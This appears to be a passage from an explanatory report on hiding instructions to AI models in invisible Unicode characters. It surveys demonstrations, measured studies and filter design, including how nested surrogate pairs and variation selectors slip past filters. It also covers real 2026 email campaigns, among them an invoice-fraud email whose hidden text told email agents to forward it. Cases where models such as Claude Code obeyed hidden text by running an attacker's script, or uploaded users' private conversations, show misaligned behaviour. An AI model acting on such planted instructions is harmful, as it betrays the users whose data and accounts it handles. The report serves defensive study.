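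FireTail's *Peek a Boo 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) then tested a related method that hides text behind an emoji. The attack worked on Gemini at the first attempt and on Grok at the second, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant. DeepSeek's better result doesn't mean that it had started to filter tag characters, because its model may have been unable to read the emoji encoding.

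### Why Claude looks both protected and vulnerable

Weeks after Rehberger used tag characters to steer an agent running on Claude, FireTail found that Claude seemed to remove them. Both results can be right because they concern different products. Rehberger's February 2026 tests of agent "skills" help illustrate this.

A skill is a folder with a file of written instructions, which an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and they have since become an open standard that agents from several companies use. People share skills online, much like software, so a user may install one from a stranger.

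For Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, Rehberger copied a skill about security practices from OpenAI's public collection and added a hidden instruction. The file still looked normal, so a person who reviewed every visible word would have approved it. When he used the skill in Claude Code, the agent printed a phrase he had chosen, then downloaded a script from his website and ran it. He had set Claude Code to run commands without asking, which removed one chance to stop the attack. The skill's origin made no difference because OpenAI's filter protects OpenAI's models, and Claude Code sent the file to Anthropic's.

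When Rehberger repeated the test on 10 February, Claude Code now consistently detected the invisible characters and refused to follow the instructions they encoded. He thought Anthropic had changed something within the past week, but couldn't tell whether it was a deliberate defence. At about the same time, he checked skills on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, and found no such protection.

| Product using Claude | When | What happened to hidden text | Source |
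|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer, before its fix | mid-2025 | Claude often followed it and sometimes refused | Embrace The Red |
| Claude, probably the chat product | September 2025 | The product appeared to remove it | Cyber Security News |
| GitHub Copilot with a Claude 4.5 model | by February 2026 | Claude followed it | Embrace The Red |
| Claude Code, reading a skill | early February 2026 | Claude followed it | Embrace The Red |
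| Claude Code, reading a skill | 10 February 2026 | Claude Code detected it and refused | Embrace The Red |
| claude.ai, using a skill | February 2026 | No detection | Embrace The Red |

The chat website, the coding agent and other companies' products each pass text to Claude by a separate route, so a filter on one does not protect the others. A single product can also have several routes. Anthropic's chat product may have cleaned typed messages but not installed skills, which would reconcile its two test results. Anthropic could also have changed something between the tests.

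Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code at the end of March 2026, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*. An analysis by zhanghandong found a 92-line module in the code that removes dangerous Unicode characters, and describes it as a defence against hidden text in MCP tool output. This module probably doesn't explain the refusal Rehberger saw in February, because if Claude Code had deleted the characters from the skill, Claude would have had nothing to refuse. More likely, the hidden text was still there and either the model or a separate check recognised it.

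So Anthropic has built at least one filter of the kind it leaves other developers to build. It has also fixed a hidden-prompt flaw in its chat product, claude.ai. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes links that opened claude.ai with a prompt already typed in, part of which the user couldn't see. The hidden part, concealed with HTML rather than tag characters, made Claude search the user's past conversations and upload private information to an attacker's account. Anthropic's position seems consistent if it regards hidden text as a flaw in a product but not in a model, though this leaves developers who build on the model to find that out for themselves.

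Rehberger also scanned OpenAI's skills and those on OpenClaw Hub, a public collection for the OpenClaw agent, for real attacks of this kind. He found invisible characters but nothing that looked like a malicious instruction. Most belonged to ordinary emoji, and a few were test cases for security scanners. Other kinds of malicious skill were already common, so attackers apparently hadn't needed to hide their text.

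Neither Google nor Anthropic appears to have announced an API-level filter for tag characters since then. Both have released newer models, so the results from 2025 and early 2026 may not apply to their current models.

Applications have also been slow to show users hidden text. In 2025, Rehberger warned in Embrace The Red's *MCP* that an MCP tool's description could contain tag characters that Claude would receive but even a careful user would not see. In July 2026, Vaughan's *The Invisible Payload* discussed a new paper by Rashidi on the same weakness. Before an agent uses a new tool, the user reads its name and description and decides whether to approve it. Rashidi found that no mainstream terminal, chat window or code editor displayed the hidden part of the description, although the tokenizer still received it.

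## What tests, filters and real attacks have shown, 2025 to 2026

Rehberger's demonstrations proved that hidden text could steer an AI system, but a demonstration only has to work once. Two studies in 2026 measured how often models followed such text, and their results differ sharply. Meanwhile, email security companies began to find tag characters in real attacks.

### How often models follow hidden text

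Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic would follow instructions written in text that machines can read but people can't see. The title refers to ordinary CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles that people can solve but machines can't. Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and hid in each an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. A model counted as following the instruction only if it gave the hidden answer and left out the correct one.

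Graves hid the instructions using either tag characters or zero-width binary. Zero-width binary uses two invisible characters as 0 and 1 and spells each letter with eight of them, so a 12-character instruction takes up 96 invisible characters, compared with 12 in tag characters.

The study also varied how much help the model got. Some runs gave no hint. In others, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) either named the invisible characters and said they contained an instruction, or gave the complete decoding rules. The final runs combined the complete rules with a more aggressive hidden instruction, which told the model to ignore everything it had been told before. Graves tested each setup with and without a tool for running Python code, and collected 8,308 answers.

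The hints made models much more likely to follow the hidden text. With no hint and no tool, no model followed it more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool alone, the rates were between 0 and 11%. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed text hidden in tag characters in every run.

Averages over all four hint levels conceal that gap, but they are useful for comparing models and encodings:

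| Model | Without tool | With tool | Tag characters | Zero-width binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 41.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 43.3% | 18.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.5% |

The tool helps because the model can write a few lines of code to decode the text instead of recognising the letters itself.

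The Claude models followed instructions hidden in both tag characters and zero-width binary, while GPT-5.2 followed only those in zero-width binary. Graves concludes that Anthropic's models follow tag characters more often and OpenAI's follow zero-width binary more often. This is roughly right for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, but Haiku 4.5 followed zero-width binary slightly more often.

Graves suggests that tokenizers or training data explain the difference, but OpenAI's filter seems a likelier explanation. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed instructions encoded in zero-width binary about 70% of the time. Tag characters are easier to decode, since each letter needs only a subtraction, so the model should have been able to read them too if they had reached it.

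Graves reports that aggressive wording made Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 less likely to comply and Sonnet 4 more likely, with Sonnet's rate rising from 43.7% to 59.6%. But every aggressive instruction came with complete decoding rules, while the average for milder instructions appears to include runs without any hint, which lower it. This difference in hints may explain Sonnet's entire increase.

The hinted results matter more if an attacker can supply the hint. Graves points out that someone who controls only an email or web page can't edit the system prompt, so he treats the hinted runs as a measure of what models can decode. But an attacker can put a hint in the visible part of the email. Rehberger did something similar to Amazon's coding agent, using a visible phrase that told Claude to decode what followed. Such a phrase might make a reader suspicious, and a model ought to give it less weight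 than its developer's prompt. Graves did not test hints in the visible text of an email, so the success rate for this kind of attack could be anywhere between the two extremes.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models than all five in the study.

### Catching pasted homework

In the second study, *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) used hidden instructions to try to help teachers identify students who paste an assignment into a chatbot and hand in the reply unread. Their free web tool, SteganoPrompt, adds an instruction in tag characters to the assignment. The instruction is for the chatbot to begin its reply with a reminder that students should do their own work and disclose any help from AI, and to end with a fixed code phrase. The teacher then searches the submissions for that phrase.

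This works only if the hidden text survives on its way to the student. It came through intact in Word, Google Docs, PDF, Slack, Gmail, Outlook and three common systems for distributing coursework. It was lost in posts on X, where Goodside first showed the trick, and in some versions of Apple Notes.

The researchers gave each model four assignments, three times each, finishing by the end of July 2026. Claude models up to version 4, Google's Gemini, Grok 4 Fast and Alibaba's large Qwen3 model produced the code phrase every time. DeepSeek's models and Mistral's Codestral did so in a minority of trials. The latest GPT-5 models, Meta's Llama and Mistral's larger general models never produced it, probably because the characters were lost before the model could read them. Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 received the characters but never acted on them. These ratings also draw on vendors' announcements and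 other people's tests, so they are harder to interpret than a count of each model's twelve trials would be.

Claude always complied without any hint in this test, while Graves found that unhinted models almost never did. The tasks were very different, which may explain the conflict. Graves asked the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one and didn't count replies containing both. Aiersilan and colleagues asked only for some extra lines and counted the phrase wherever it appeared. They also used the public chat product instead of the API, and chat products may come with their own tools and instructions. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

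The homework task is probably the better guide to security risk. In the Copilot exploit, the assistant could answer the user and carry out the attacker's instructions in the same reply, so an attacker doesn't usually need the model to abandon the user's request. Graves's near-zero rates may make attacks without hints look harder than they are.

On 5 August, the researchers tested what students could do about the hidden text without special software. They tried each method up to six times on each of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash. Telling the model to ignore instructions inside the pasted assignment nearly always removed the code phrase. Asking the model to restate the assignment, then pasting the restatement into a new chat, removed the phrase every time.

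When the user asked for a clean answer with no reminders, signatures or closing lines, Gemini 3.6 Flash left out the phrase requested by the hidden text. The two larger models still included it, Gemini 3.1 Pro in all six trials and Grok 4.5 in five. On Grok's website, the model's displayed reasoning noted the conflict before the model followed the hidden text. The sample is small, and the hidden text was inside the user's own message, which a model has more reason to obey than a stranger's email. Even so, the results suggest that visible instructions don't reliably take priority over hidden ones.

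Two newer models behaved differently. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't produce the phrase, which fits OpenAI's filtering. Claude Opus 5 read the hidden instruction, told the user about it and didn't carry it out. Claude Code had started responding similarly in February.

The researchers have not tried the method in a classroom, so nobody knows how many students it would catch. They advise teachers to announce that they may check submissions, and to treat a match as a reason to talk to the student, not as proof of cheating. The announcement may deter more students than the hidden text catches, but it also gives them a reason to look for a trick, and they can delete the characters with a line of code.

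### How to build a filter, and what it misses

A basic filter reads text one code point at a time and deletes everything from U+E0000 to U+E007F. In Python, a single pass is enough. Java needs more care because it stores text in 16-bit units, and each tag character takes up a pair of them.

An attacker can exploit this by nesting one pair inside another, with two first halves followed by two second halves. The filter deletes the middle pair, which brings the outer halves together to form a new tag character at a point the filter has already passed. AWS therefore repeats the deletion until the text stops changing. Its code also deletes any unpaired half, because many models can reassemble a character from two stray halves.

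AWS's code makes no exception for the three flag emoji that use tag characters. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) reports that a Microsoft detection rule at first flagged every email containing a tag character, and repeatedly caught legitimate messages with one of the three flags. Microsoft then excluded those flags. A filter can do the same by keeping tag characters only when they complete one of the three exact sequences. If it kept everything that follows a black flag, an attacker could get a hidden sentence through by putting a flag in front of it.

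Even a perfect filter for the Tags block lets other invisible characters through. Unicode has 256 *variation selectors*, which choose between forms of the character before them, such as the plain and colourful versions of an emoji. A byte also has 256 possible values, so a run of variation selectors can carry any data. Rehberger's "Sneaky Bits" uses only two invisible characters, which stand for 0 and 1, as in Graves's zero-width binary. It needs far more characters than tags do, but it can encode any language and any kind of file.

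Models often need help to read these encodings, but Graves's results for GPT-5.2 suggest that this gives only limited protection. The model followed almost no instructions in tag characters, but it followed most of those in zero-width binary once it had a hint and could run Python. Embrace The Red found in 2025 that some models could already decode such text without tools, and expects decoding to become more reliable as models improve.

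Deleting every invisible character would damage legitimate text, because some Indian scripts need zero-width joiners, many emoji need variation selectors, and right-to-left languages use invisible marks to control text direction. Rehberger suggests flagging messages with an unusually large number of hidden characters and limiting the length of a model's input and output. Length limits would most hinder encodings that use many hidden characters per letter, such as Sneaky Bits. Graves proposes watching for agents that write code to decode invisible text, since few ordinary tasks require it.

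Attackers also use invisible characters against ordinary software. *Obfuscated Files or Information*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack methods, describes malicious code that looks like blank space in a file until a script reassembles and runs it. Cleaning a language model's input would not stop this attack, because no model is involved.

### Millions of emails about business loans

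Microsoft had written its detection rule to look for prompt injection in email. For a while the rule mostly found harmless messages, many from security companies and researchers testing tag characters. It flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day.

The new messages offered business loans and credit, and came from senders with names such as "digitalcapitalboost". Microsoft counted 148 of these sender domains on the first day, and found that 28 words were enough to form the names of the 20 busiest. The emails went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service, which made them look more like ordinary advertising. Volume peaked at 2.37 million messages on 26 February. The sender was active mainly on weekdays and almost stopped at weekends, cut the volume by about 80% by late March, and largely stopped using tag characters after 15 May.

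The emails Microsoft examined used tag characters to disguise words from spam filters, not to hide instructions from readers as Goodside had. The sender had put a single tag character, the invisible version of a space, inside words that a filter might look for. A reader still saw "funding", but a filter searching for that word found "fun" and "ding" separated by the tag character. The break can also confuse a filter based on machine learning, because its tokenizer may no longer split the word into the usual units.

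Microsoft calls this ASCII smuggling, though it concedes that the term is loose here because the characters carried no message. Spammers have split words with other invisible characters for years. Microsoft thinks AI security research brought the Tags block to this sender's attention. That is plausible, since the block is obscure and the usual characters are well known, but there is no direct evidence of where the sender got the idea.

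The trick doesn't seem to have worked well against Microsoft. Defences that didn't depend on noticing tag characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation and on the links, flagged over 99% of the messages. The rest could still have been thousands of messages on a busy day. Microsoft does not report how many reached an inbox, and its figures cover only its own customers. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its checks give the same result with or without invisible characters.

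Tag characters may have made the emails easier to catch. Apart from their use in the three flag emoji, they are so rare in normal mail that their presence is a strong sign of something wrong. The wider campaign began before the sender adopted them and continued afterwards, which suggests they weren't essential to it.

### An invoice with instructions for an AI agent

Criminals were also trying prompt injection by email in 2026. In June, the email protection company Sublime Security reported that almost all the cases it saw were attempts to make an AI security tool judge a malicious email harmless (Scholten and Filar, 2026, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*). Some attackers did this by adding innocent text in a tiny font. "We did not see it work," a researcher said of that method in IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but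 AI*.

On 22 October 2026, Sublime Security observed an attack on a different target, the AI agents that read and handle a company's email. Its page *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists the 26 October report as "Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents". Twelve days earlier, the company had published another post about attackers hiding text in tag characters.

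According to *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026), the campaign's emails went mainly to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts, and appeared to come from the company's chief executive or a co-founder. Each contained an invoice for about $88,000, supposedly from a cybersecurity firm, along with a faked earlier conversation and a 10% discount that was about to expire. These are ordinary invoice fraud tactics and could have worked on a person without any AI.

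In the hidden text, the attacker instructed an agent to forward the email, with its PDF invoice unchanged, to an address at the target company that looked as if it belonged to accounts payable. The attacker wrote the instruction in tag characters and formatted it as tiny white text in a box with no height or width. Most email programs would have hidden the tag characters anyway, so the formatting may have been a precaution against programs that display them as boxes or symbols.

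An agent that obeyed wouldn't have paid anything or sent secrets outside the company. But an invoice forwarded from the financial controller's mailbox would look as though the controller had already seen it, and some companies automatically process whatever arrives at such an address. Email agents also routinely forward invoices, so the request would have stood out less than an order to transfer money.

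No agent is known to have followed the hidden instructions. Sublime tried the emails on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary of the email, and some recognised the attack and advised the user to report it. Trent mentions no model that forwarded the invoice. If a summary omits the hidden text, the model may have ignored it or never received it. The summaries also don't show what the models would do with permission to send email.

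The two studies give only a rough idea of the attacker's chances. As Trent describes it, the hidden text came with no decoding hint, and instructions without a hint almost never worked in Graves's test. But the Gemini and Grok models in the homework study followed unhinted text in every unguarded trial, including those in August 2026. The attack would have been most likely to succeed against an agent built on one of those models, with permission to forward mail and no filter in front of it.
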